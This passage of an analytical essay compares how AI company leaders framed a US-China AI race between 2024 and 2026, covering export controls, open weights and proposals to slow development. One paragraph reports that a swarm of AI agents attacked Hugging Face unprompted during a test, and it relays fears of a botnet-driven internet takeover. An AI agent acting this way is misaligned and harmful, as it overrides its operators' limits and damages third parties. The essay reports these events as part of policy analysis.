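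Amodei later focused more on whether the coalition would stay democratic. In January 2026 he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder. He worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", because a leader would no longer need soldiers or their consent. He still wanted to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Anthropic had a Pentagon contract by then, and the two had a public dispute that year.

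The left-wing magazine Current Affairs called it childlike to picture democracies locked in battle with autocracies. Its article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* lists dangers that Amodei thinks possible, including swarms of armed drones and a global totalitarian dictatorship, and objects that he is hurrying to build the technology anyway, partly because he fears the Chinese Communist Party. If each side builds it because it thinks the other will, the result is an arms race. That is a fair account of how such a race starts, but it doesn't show that a democracy would be safer if it stopped alone.

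### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), which challenged the assumption that the builders of AGI would stay in control of it. He argued that if the West adopted the entente strategy, China almost certainly would too, and both sides would cut corners on safety to win. He thought AGI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it. Whichever side built it first would then lose control of it, and everyone would lose.

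Tegmark called this a suicide race because both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. How bad the Chinese government is doesn't affect this argument, because that government would not be in charge afterwards either. Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and other supporters of the strategy agreed that smarter-than-human AI could escape human control. Unlike him, they predicted that they would manage to prevent it.

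Tegmark wanted countries to develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding drugs or preventing road deaths. Each country would set its own safety standards, as countries do for medicines and aircraft. Nobody could deploy AGI until its makers gave quantitative safety guarantees, just as makers of jet engines must show a very low rate of failure. Tegmark expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, and then to press everyone else to follow.

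A calculation with invented numbers helps show what he and Amodei disagree about. In this example, a controlled democratic lead scores 100, an agreement under which nobody builds uncontrolled AGI scores 80, a controlled authoritarian lead scores 20, and loss of control scores 0. Democracies would win a race 70 per cent of the time, and the winner, whoever it was, would lose control half the time. Racing then has an average score of 38, half of (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20). Dropping out while the rival continues has an average score of only 10, half of 20. So even an enormous risk of losing control isn't by itself a reason to drop out alone.

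Suppose that a failed attempt to reach an agreement would delay the democracies and cut their chance of winning from 70 to 50 per cent. If the winner has a 50 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the attempt is worth making if it has more than about a 16 per cent chance of success. If the risk of losing control is only 5 per cent, the attempt needs about a 66 per cent chance. Two people who agree completely about China could therefore give opposite advice if one has more confidence in engineers' ability to keep AI under control.

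Tegmark took his slogan, "the only winning move is not to play", from the film *WarGames*. A commenter on his post replied that the winning move is an agreement, which is quite different and much harder. Another thought the central question was whether loss of control is more likely, or worse, than more or less permanent authoritarianism.

Tegmark's account of how an agreement would come about is the least convincing part of his case. A government has a selfish reason to be strict about dangerous drugs, because approving one harms mainly its own citizens, but it might develop a risky military AI in the hope of gaining an advantage before anything goes wrong. Tegmark was also very confident that the entente strategy would make China race, though China might race whatever the Americans did. But if, as Transformer reported, Beijing's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI at all, an American rush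 to build it could turn China into the rival that the strategy was meant to beat.

### What a lead could buy

Supporters of the entente strategy can answer Tegmark by arguing that a lead would make caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made this argument a few months earlier in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the greatest danger was a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear of losing, so every month of lead would matter for safety too. A country can stop for a year to fix a problem and still be ahead if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months.

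Amodei adopted a version of this in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggesting that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI a little more slowly and carefully. The critical review *On the Adolescence of Technology* describes his strategy as relying on humanity's record of pulling through at the last minute.

This is a good reply to Tegmark if the leader uses its lead to improve safety, but the 2024 version of the plan gave the leader no reason to do so. Under the plan, democracies would scale quickly, but it set no point at which they should stop. A country that has just pulled ahead can always find a reason to go a little further before slowing down.

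It also isn't clear who would use the lead to slow down. Several American companies hold the lead over China, and they compete with one another. If Anthropic took a year of an eighteen-month national lead to test its models, OpenAI could use that year to overtake it. The lead gives companies time for testing only if the leading ones slow down together, which requires an agreement between them or a law. The lead would also end if someone stole the best model's weights.

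Nobody knows how much time the safety work needs. If a year or two would be enough, the entente strategy could provide it. Tegmark wrote that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for beneficial AGI, which is longer than any lead Anthropic has proposed.

### Chips, before and after the essay

Amodei had called for a secure chip supply chain in his Senate testimony of July 2023, and he later traced his interest in security back further. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, its president, Michael Froman, asked him to answer the cynic who thinks that Anthropic's mission is just marketing. Amodei recalled that he and his co-founders had seen AI's implications for national security while they were still at OpenAI, which most of them left around the end of 2020. It suited him to say so by then, so his 2023 testimony is better evidence of his early interest,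 because it was public and came more than a year before the essay.

When DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington in January 2025, Amodei cited it as a reason to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to the legal research institute LawAI. He argued that the most capable systems would need far more chips than DeepSeek had, so limits could still determine whether China had them as soon as the United States did.

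Amodei's argument can be tested because it predicts that Chinese companies will fall further behind as training requires more chips. He would be wrong if they kept pace with the American leaders for years while using far fewer. Without that prediction, he could be criticised for using any result to support the same policy. He said that the controls needed to be stricter when a Chinese model turned out to be good, but he could have said that they were working if Chinese models had been poor.

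Anthropic repeated the case in Senate testimony that December. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He criticised the Biden administration for not acting decisively or quickly enough.

In 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for where the United States and China might stand in AI in 2028. In one, China catches up with the help of American chips. Anthropic wanted tighter controls to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argued that the democracies' main task was not to waste the advantage in computing power they already had. Amodei's essay that June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, made the same geopolitical argument. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared a country with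 AI facing a country without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and again called for democracies to share supply chains and deny their adversaries access.

From 2024 to 2026, Amodei consistently called for limits on China's access to chips, but his reasons broadened. In 2024 he wanted the limits mainly to help democracies win the AI race. By 2026 he also saw them as a way for democracies to win without rushing.

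### Slowing down while staying ahead

On 12 September 2026, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

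Amodei said he had seen little sense in proposals to pause AI in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Now, he thought, an extra year or two spent studying the current models could greatly reduce the risk. Under the pacing he described, companies would take long enough to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He stressed that this did not mean halting training.

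The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever other companies did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
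- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

This goes some way towards Tegmark's position. In 2024 Amodei told democracies to scale quickly, but two years later he proposed limits on how quickly they scale. He still wanted to keep the lead, and promised that coordinated pacing would preserve the United States' advantage in AI. He also warned that not building the technology might hand it to authoritarian powers. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to get tougher on smugglers and on the use of foreign data centres by remote access. Through remote access, a Chinese company can rent banned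 chips in a third country without importing them.

Amodei told CBS News that the "hardest dilemma" was what to do if China or others refused to slow down, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China* (2026). He thought that an agreement among the main players on a speed limit would be the most important long-term measure, but that AI's military value gave them strong reasons not to agree. Infobae mentioned limits on military uses of biology and on AI systems' ability to improve themselves as possible terms of the agreement with authoritarian governments.

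If American companies delay by a year and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks by a year. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, so a slowdown without Chinese participation could use up the whole lead unless chip limits slowed China as well. This explains why he called for both restraint and tougher controls, and it means his plan depends heavily on how well the controls work.

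Other writers thought the United States could restrain its AI developers before other countries did. The essay *America First* argued that only one country could produce a frontier model, and pointed out that some people say both that Chinese progress depends on America's and that China might overtake America if it paused. If Chinese developers mostly follow the American leaders, slowing the leaders would slow them too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggested that it might be good to start with domestic regulation. The project had earlier published an ambitious plan in which an international agreement came before serious domestic rules.

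### Support from Altman, refusals from Trump and Beijing

Altman agreed with Amodei and announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators inside. Only that summer, Altman had apparently criticised Amodei as too ready to trade liberty for safety. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other company heads also backed the call. Agreeing to admit evaluators is much easier than agreeing to delay releases, and neither company promised to slow down alone.

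President Trump refused. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right. Company leaders had told politicians two years earlier how much depended on winning, and in September 2026 Trump used the same argument against them.

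Beijing's reaction was hostile as well. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). *China Daily*, another state newspaper, said the companies also wanted favourable policies at home and continued investor enthusiasm. It added that a global safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

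The complaint about exclusion is only partly fair. Amodei did propose coordination with authoritarian governments, but companies in democratic countries would agree on standards among themselves, possibly before China had any say. China's government will also not easily believe that someone who proposes cutting off its chips wants its help with safety. Limits on chips make a slowdown less risky for the United States but make an agreement with China harder to reach.

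There was some common ground. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI may go beyond human control. *China Daily* also called for cooperation and welcomed a planned safety dialogue between the two countries. By mid-September, though, only the companies had responded favourably to the plan, and without government help they could carry out little more than the part about evaluators.

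### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic lost little by supporting export controls, since it buys chips but does not sell them, and Chinese developers have become serious competitors on price. Tom's Hardware reported that many users had moved from expensive frontier models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1, to cheaper ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A chief executive who cared nothing about democracy might still want those developers to have fewer chips. Critics have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

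Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it gave up some business by extending the ban to companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China or another restricted region. According to Chhabra, no other frontier AI company had done this. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore or London could no longer use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, even if it was already a paying customer.

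Part of this ban also served Anthropic's interests. Amodei has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, which means training their own models on its answers. Cutting off AI developers that use Claude through foreign subsidiaries makes it harder for them to copy some of what Anthropic spent heavily to create. But a Chinese-owned retailer or bank probably had no plans to build a rival model, so Anthropic lost its business without gaining any commercial protection. Anthropic may have gained some useful goodwill in Washington. The ban is still better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because other frontier companies had the same chance to please Washington and kept their customers.

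The call to slow down is harder to judge. Letting outsiders inspect the company is a real concession, since they may report embarrassing incidents, and Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else. A limit on the pace of progress would be a bigger sacrifice, but only if it took effect, and it would also apply to competitors. Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that other companies would struggle to catch them. A general slowdown might help them keep that lead. Alberto also noted that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic would be much more persuasive if it announced that it was holding back a finished model while OpenAI released one.

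Amodei's support for strict chip controls has lasted longer than most of Altman's positions. He took this position before the 2024 election and kept it under Trump, whose AI adviser David Sacks wanted Chinese customers to use American technology. In a statement on American AI leadership responding to criticism of the company, Anthropic said it shared the administration's aim of keeping the lead but would say so when it disagreed. Amodei's persistence is weak evidence of sincerity, since strict controls suited Anthropic commercially throughout, but it suggests he was not only telling those in power what they wanted to hear.

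Amodei's change of mind about speed looks more like a strategic update. He said what he used to think, named the events that changed his view, and explained why the same proposal had seemed pointless to him three years earlier. Altman did none of this when he dropped licensing from his proposals in 2024.

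## Which other leaders joined in and which held back

Mark Zuckerberg published his own case for a democratic lead in AI on 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's article. Both men considered China a threat and wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead. But Zuckerberg wanted companies to publish their best models, while Altman wanted them to guard theirs more closely.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

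Zuckerberg's company, Meta, released Llama 3.1 that week, an open-weight model that it said was as good as the best closed ones. Pigman (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* that opponents of open models were telling Washington that countries like China could turn Llama into a weapon. Zuckerberg answered them in an open letter, and Hasnain (2024) quoted its paragraph on China in full in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

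Zuckerberg thought America's advantage was "decentralized and open innovation". He argued that closing the models would not keep them from China, because its spies are very good, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from able to prevent theft. If every company closed its models, he said, a few big firms and America's adversaries would have the best ones, start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out, and the United States would be more likely not to lead at all. He wanted the leading companies to build an open ecosystem and work closely with the government and its allies, which he hoped would give them a "sustainable first-mover advantage".

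Zuckerberg and Altman both expected China to try to steal American models. Altman asked the government to help prevent the theft, while Zuckerberg assumed it would succeed. Their disagreement was therefore partly about computer security, and they could in principle have settled that part by finding out how well companies can protect their models.

Even if Zuckerberg was right about the spies, that isn't enough reason for companies to publish their models. Theft takes time and may fail, whereas a Chinese company can download an open model the day it is released, and so can groups too small to run a spying operation. His plan produces an American lead only if openness helps Americans more than it helps the Chinese developers using the same files. It might, if programmers everywhere got used to building on American models. That would give the United States influence over other countries' technology,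 which is close to what David Sacks later meant by winning, but not the military superiority that Amodei wanted from his entente strategy.

Openness also suited Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg said that giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that sells access to models. Pigman traced Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for openness to his resentment of Apple, whose iPhone rules limit what Meta's apps can do. Doubters said Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the competition with a free model.

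A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Meta hired a new research team and began to favour proprietary models that it could charge for, according to Griffin and Wagner (2026) in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. He partly reversed this change in August 2026, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for a version of the more powerful Muse Spark. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) thought that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

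Zuckerberg's view of China hardly changed between 2018 and 2026, but the policy he drew from it changed with Meta's plans. In 2024 he argued that openness would keep America ahead, and it is hard to see why that stopped being true when Meta wanted to sell access to its models. He said he was closing them for safety reasons, and he may have been sincere. But AI was considerably more capable, and presumably more dangerous, when he returned to openness a year later.

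Zuckerberg used some of his strongest race rhetoric in the essay he published with Muse Glimmer. He wanted the United States and other democratic countries to lead, and warned that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He also praised the export controls on chips for slowing foreign laboratories and wanted to keep them. A trade group representing Meta and others had resisted stricter controls, according to Transformer.

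Zuckerberg did not want the government to ban Chinese models, though. The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals* reported that he said so on 28 July 2026, after senior officials had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covertly training on American models. This is modest evidence that he was sincere, because a ban would have removed some of Meta's closest competitors in open models. But he may also have worried that if the government banned foreign open models for security reasons, it might next question whether American ones were safe.

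Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended open models and showed little interest in which country led. In 2024 he warned that a handful of companies might come to control the AI systems through which people get their information. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in January 2025, he wrote that it showed open models surpassing proprietary ones, not China surpassing the United States. He said DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including Meta's.

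A Chinese company had used American openness to catch up. LeCun saw this as how science should work, but it was awkward for anyone who wanted openness to keep America ahead.

### Wang's "AI war"

Alexandr Wang went further than any of the others. He ran Scale AI, which supplied frontier AI companies with labelled training data but did not compete with them to build the best model. He had already made his argument in 2023, when he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country quickest to bring new technology into war-fighting would win. Scale had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense the year before, according to Transformer.

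On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). It directed readers to a letter, which Scale AI also published on its website. In the letter, Wang described "a new kind of technological arms race" and said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He also said that China's government was spending about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use, though he gave no source for that figure in the letter.

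Wang asked Trump to do five things:

- **Spending.** Exceed China's public funding for putting AI to use, and spend more of the money on computing power and data.
- **Workforce.** Set up a task force to review the regulations that affect AI jobs.
- **Government data.** Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027.
- **Energy.** Aim for the cheapest energy and electricity in the world.
- **Safety.** Regulate AI by sector and use, and have a federal standards institute develop ways to test advanced models.

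Wang said the US government put roughly 90 per cent of its AI investment into algorithms, mostly academic and theoretical research, while technology companies put about 60 per cent into computing power, 30 per cent into data and 10 per cent into algorithms. He wanted the government to adopt the companies' split. That would at least triple data's share of public money, since data and computing power together got only about 10 per cent. Scale sold data, would have been well placed to help agencies organise theirs, and was moving into testing. In a television interview that week (transcribed by GoTranscript), Wang promoted both the advertisement and Humanity's Last Exam, a new test for AI models.

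Wang openly explained why he bought the advertisement that week, telling Albergotti that the new administration wanted the industry's advice. "They're listening," he said. But he had been saying similar things for years, and Albergotti thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss the ideas as self-interested hype. He linked Wang's patriotism to his upbringing in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents were physicists at the national laboratory. Wang may well have built a company around something he already believed.

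In the letter, Alexandr Wang wrote about America, its adversaries and victory, and never mentioned democracy. He was also blunter than Altman or Amodei about priorities, telling Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." In April 2025 he repeated the case to a House committee, listing the steps the country had to take to "stay ahead of China" (Wang, 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*). Later that year Zuckerberg hired him to help lead Meta's AI work.

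### Suleyman's self-fulfilling prophecy

Mustafa Suleyman disputed the whole idea of a race a month before Altman's article. He had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, and had been chief executive of Microsoft AI since March 2024. In late June, the CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, according to Aspen Ideas' notes on the event.

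When Sorkin asked about competition with China, Suleyman replied that it was wrong to imagine a finish line and that one country's gain need not be the other's loss. He warned that if Americans treated the competition as a new Cold War, their view could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" with catastrophic results. He wanted the two countries to look for ways to cooperate and coexist while acknowledging that their values differ. Futu's *Microsoft AI leader discusses China-US AI competition*, a translated summary from a Chinese business newspaper, reports these remarks. Much of the American coverage focused on his remark in the same interview that content on the open web had long been "freeware" that anyone could copy, according to heise's *Head of Microsoft AI considers content on the internet to be "freeware"*.

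Max Tegmark made a similar argument that October, warning that China would copy the entente strategy if the West adopted it. Such a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to tell from a correct one, because both end with two countries racing and each side able to say that the other started it. Suleyman's warning matters most if China's leaders had not yet decided by 2024 how to treat AI, since gentler language from American executives would have changed little if they had. It was also late to warn against starting a confrontation, because the export controls were already more than a year and a half old.

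Suleyman had recommended using chips to hold AI back. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* proposed ten steps for "containment", or keeping powerful technologies under human control. One was to buy time by exploiting choke points in the supply of hardware. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, and he suggested that the thinking behind the export controls against China could apply at home, to limit who builds the most powerful AI. He would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than regulate too late. Yet he saw a danger in autocracies, which he expected to use AI to "turbocharge surveillance".

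Suleyman's two positions can fit together, because someone who wants everyone to develop AI more slowly can support chip restrictions without wanting any country to win. But by the reasoning he used at Aspen, restricting China's access to chips could help bring about the hostility he feared, whatever the motive.

He had also changed employers in between. In 2023 he ran Inflection, a start-up with a companion chatbot, and he later joined Microsoft. GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?* explained that Microsoft wanted to serve both the American and the Chinese markets and recruit Chinese talent, while the White House was considering a rule that would require licences to sell cloud services to Chinese customers. A calmer relationship with China was therefore good for Microsoft's business. He would also be expected to favour one because his main fear, since before he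 joined the company, was losing control of AI.

Suleyman kept to this view after Trump returned to office, when race rhetoric was more welcome in Washington. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) still presented the announcement as Microsoft's entry into a race in their news report, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman didn't speak for all of Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, had testified in May alongside Altman at the Senate hearing about beating China.

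### Hassabis, and Google's new principles

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, runs Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In a 2024 podcast interview, he said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI arrived within the next decade. He still thought the best way to manage the last few years before AGI was a "CERN for AI", modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. This is almost the opposite of a national AGI project. If governments built AGI together, they would have much less reason to race one another to it, though much would depend on whether China was a member.

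Google and Hassabis nevertheless adopted the democratic framing. On 4 February 2025 he and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced a revision of the company's AI principles and wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. The revision dropped Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The appeal to democracy therefore helped justify removing a limit on what the company could sell.

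About a week later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Hassabis sounded quite different. He said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He thought rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and he was gloomy about the chances of that: "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement.

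Hassabis might hold both views, preferring democracies to be ahead when AGI arrives while thinking that hurrying towards it is dangerous. In person, though, he mostly emphasised the danger. In June 2025 he told a London audience that the world needed more cooperation on regulating AI but that this was "difficult" in the current geopolitical climate (The Star, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*, 2025). In April 2026 he said that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race, according to Fortune (2026). In the same remarks he mentioned China and its laboratories, but as actors whose choices would help decide the outcome.

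In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said that Chinese models might be only "months" behind American and other Western ones, according to Torre News' *China just 'months' behind U.S. AI models, Google DeepMind CEO says* (2026). Wang had treated a similar estimate as a reason to hurry. But it is also a reason to negotiate, because a country whose rival is only months behind may never get far enough ahead to be safe.

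### Musk's exception

Elon Musk's position is the hardest to classify. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said he thought China would be willing to join an international effort on AI safety. He also admitted to having vested interests in China, since his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai.

In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, a campaign website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Musk could easily have made the same argument. The bill would probably have covered xAI's models, so it might have hurt his own company. It would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

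### Comparing positions with interests

| Leader | Claim about China | Policy he drew from it | Company interest at stake | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China has nearly caught up, and its government spends far more on putting AI to use | Spend more public money on computing power and data; make agencies ready for AI | Scale sold data and AI services to AI companies and the Pentagon | Moved to Meta in 2025 |
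| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | China will get the leading models anyway, by stealing them | Publish American models; work closely with the government | Free models cost Meta little and put pressure on companies that sell theirs | Favoured closed models in 2025; partly returned to openness in 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Americans who treat China as an enemy may make it one | Look for cooperation and coexistence | Microsoft did business in China and sold to the US government | Still rejected the idea of a race to AGI in 2025 |
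| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Chinese laboratories matter to how AGI turns out, and by 2026 may be only months behind | Build AGI jointly; coordinate on safety between countries | Google competed with OpenAI and sold cloud services to governments | Co-signed Google's statement in 2025 that democracies should lead |
| Elon Musk, xAI | China would cooperate on AI safety | Regulate AI, including through SB 1047 | Tesla had a factory in Shanghai; his rocket company, SpaceX, sold to the Pentagon | Worked in the Trump administration in early 2025 |
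| Yann LeCun, Meta | Chinese progress shows the strength of open research | Keep research and models open | Meta's strategy relied on open models | Left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company |

The idea that Chinese business ties kept executives quiet fits Suleyman and Musk well. It also fits Altman and Amodei, because their companies had little Chinese business to lose. It doesn't fit Zuckerberg, who warned about China in 2024 even though Chinese advertisers had provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue the year before. It doesn't fit Hassabis either, since he preferred cooperation although Google had fairly little business in China.

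Defence sales explain Wang's race rhetoric better than any other leader's. His company, Scale, was already adapting Llama to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses when Fortune (2024) described Meta's decision that November to offer the model for military use. But selling to the military was not enough to produce such rhetoric. Microsoft's Suleyman, Google's Hassabis and SpaceX's Musk were not among the most vocal leaders, though Microsoft and Google both had shares in the Pentagon's main cloud contract and SpaceX was an important Pentagon supplier.

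Leaders who favored open models recommended similar policies but talked about China differently. Zuckerberg and LeCun both worked for Meta and wanted open models, but only Zuckerberg presented openness as a way to beat a rival country. Their jobs may explain part of the difference, since a chief executive has to persuade governments and a scientist mostly has to persuade other scientists.

It is hard to test whether dependence on government permission affected which leaders joined in, because every leader on the list needed something from Washington. All their companies needed permits and electricity for data centres. Google was also fighting antitrust cases, and Musk needed federal approval for his rockets.

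Two other patterns fit better than any of these. The first is that Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Wang, who all stressed the need to stay ahead of China, ran companies they had helped to found. Of the four leaders who didn't stress it, only Musk ran his own company, while Suleyman, Hassabis and LeCun worked for companies that belonged to others. The second pattern, which has no exceptions, is that the four who stressed the contest were born in the United States and the other four were born abroad. Perhaps people who grew up elsewhere find it less natural to see an American lead as the goal.

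But eight people are too few to show that either pattern means anything. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so a trait that four of them share but that has nothing to do with rhetoric will still match the split perfectly, in one direction or the other, 2 times in 70. Anyone who checked 35 such traits should expect about one perfect match by luck.

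## Whether the evidence of 2024 justified a change of mind

An AI executive who sincerely changed their mind about strategy in 2024 would have had a reason, such as learning that China was closer than they had thought, that AGI was nearer, or that cooperation with Beijing was less likely to work than they had hoped. Any one of these could lead an honest person to talk more about staying ahead. Altman published his article on 25 July 2024 and Amodei published his essay on 11 October, so only evidence that had reached them by those dates could have influenced what they wrote.

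### How close Chinese models were

In mid-2024 many people thought that Chinese companies were well behind. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) wrote that most Chinese language models were "quite a bit behind". They made an exception for Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which could reportedly match GPT-4 under certain conditions.

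Two open-weight releases had already made that view look a little dated. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-V2 in May, and people noticed it mainly for its very low price. The e-commerce company Alibaba released Qwen2-72B in June.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qwen2-72B scored 125.3, about the same as the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. Epoch calculated these scores later, so they are a better guide to how close Chinese models were than to what anyone knew at the time. The table compares a leading Chinese model with a leading American one on four dates.

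| Date | Chinese model | Score | American model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 117.3 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 8.5 |
| 25 July 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 4.7 |
| Mid-October 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.3 | o1-preview | 135.3 | 6.0 |
| End of December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 136.5 | o1 | 142.3 | 5.8 |

These gaps are rough estimates. Epoch's range for Qwen2-72B is 117 to 127. The July gap would be 7 points if Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were used as the American model, though Epoch's score for Gemini combines a version from May with one from September. DeepSeek-V3's score also includes an improved version from March 2025, so the December gap was probably wider than it looks.

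Even so, the gap seems to have narrowed before July 2024 and then stayed about the same. An executive watching closely that summer could have noticed that Chinese companies had reached GPT-4's level despite the chip controls. Altman didn't mention this in his article.

Amodei had somewhat better evidence by October. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, published on 19 September, scored slightly higher than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released four months before. It also slightly outscored Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, though it was trained with about a fifth of the computing power. But a week earlier OpenAI had put the Americans well ahead again by releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers.

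On 20 November DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1, and claimed results close to o1-preview's on some mathematics tests. It had followed OpenAI's new technique within ten weeks of o1-preview's release. This was the most striking sign so far that the American lead was fragile, but it came after Altman and Amodei had published their arguments.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet across a range of tests, but conceded that V3 trailed both models on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering. It reported a training cost of $5.576 million, a figure that became famous a month later.

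DeepSeek got that figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2022 export controls. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China a year after those controls.

V3 was cheap to train partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it does about an eighteenth of the work of a conventional model of the same size. DeepSeek also did many of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. V2 had already used the mixture-of-experts design and a way of compressing what the model keeps in memory, so an engineer could have studied two of the main techniques in May 2024.

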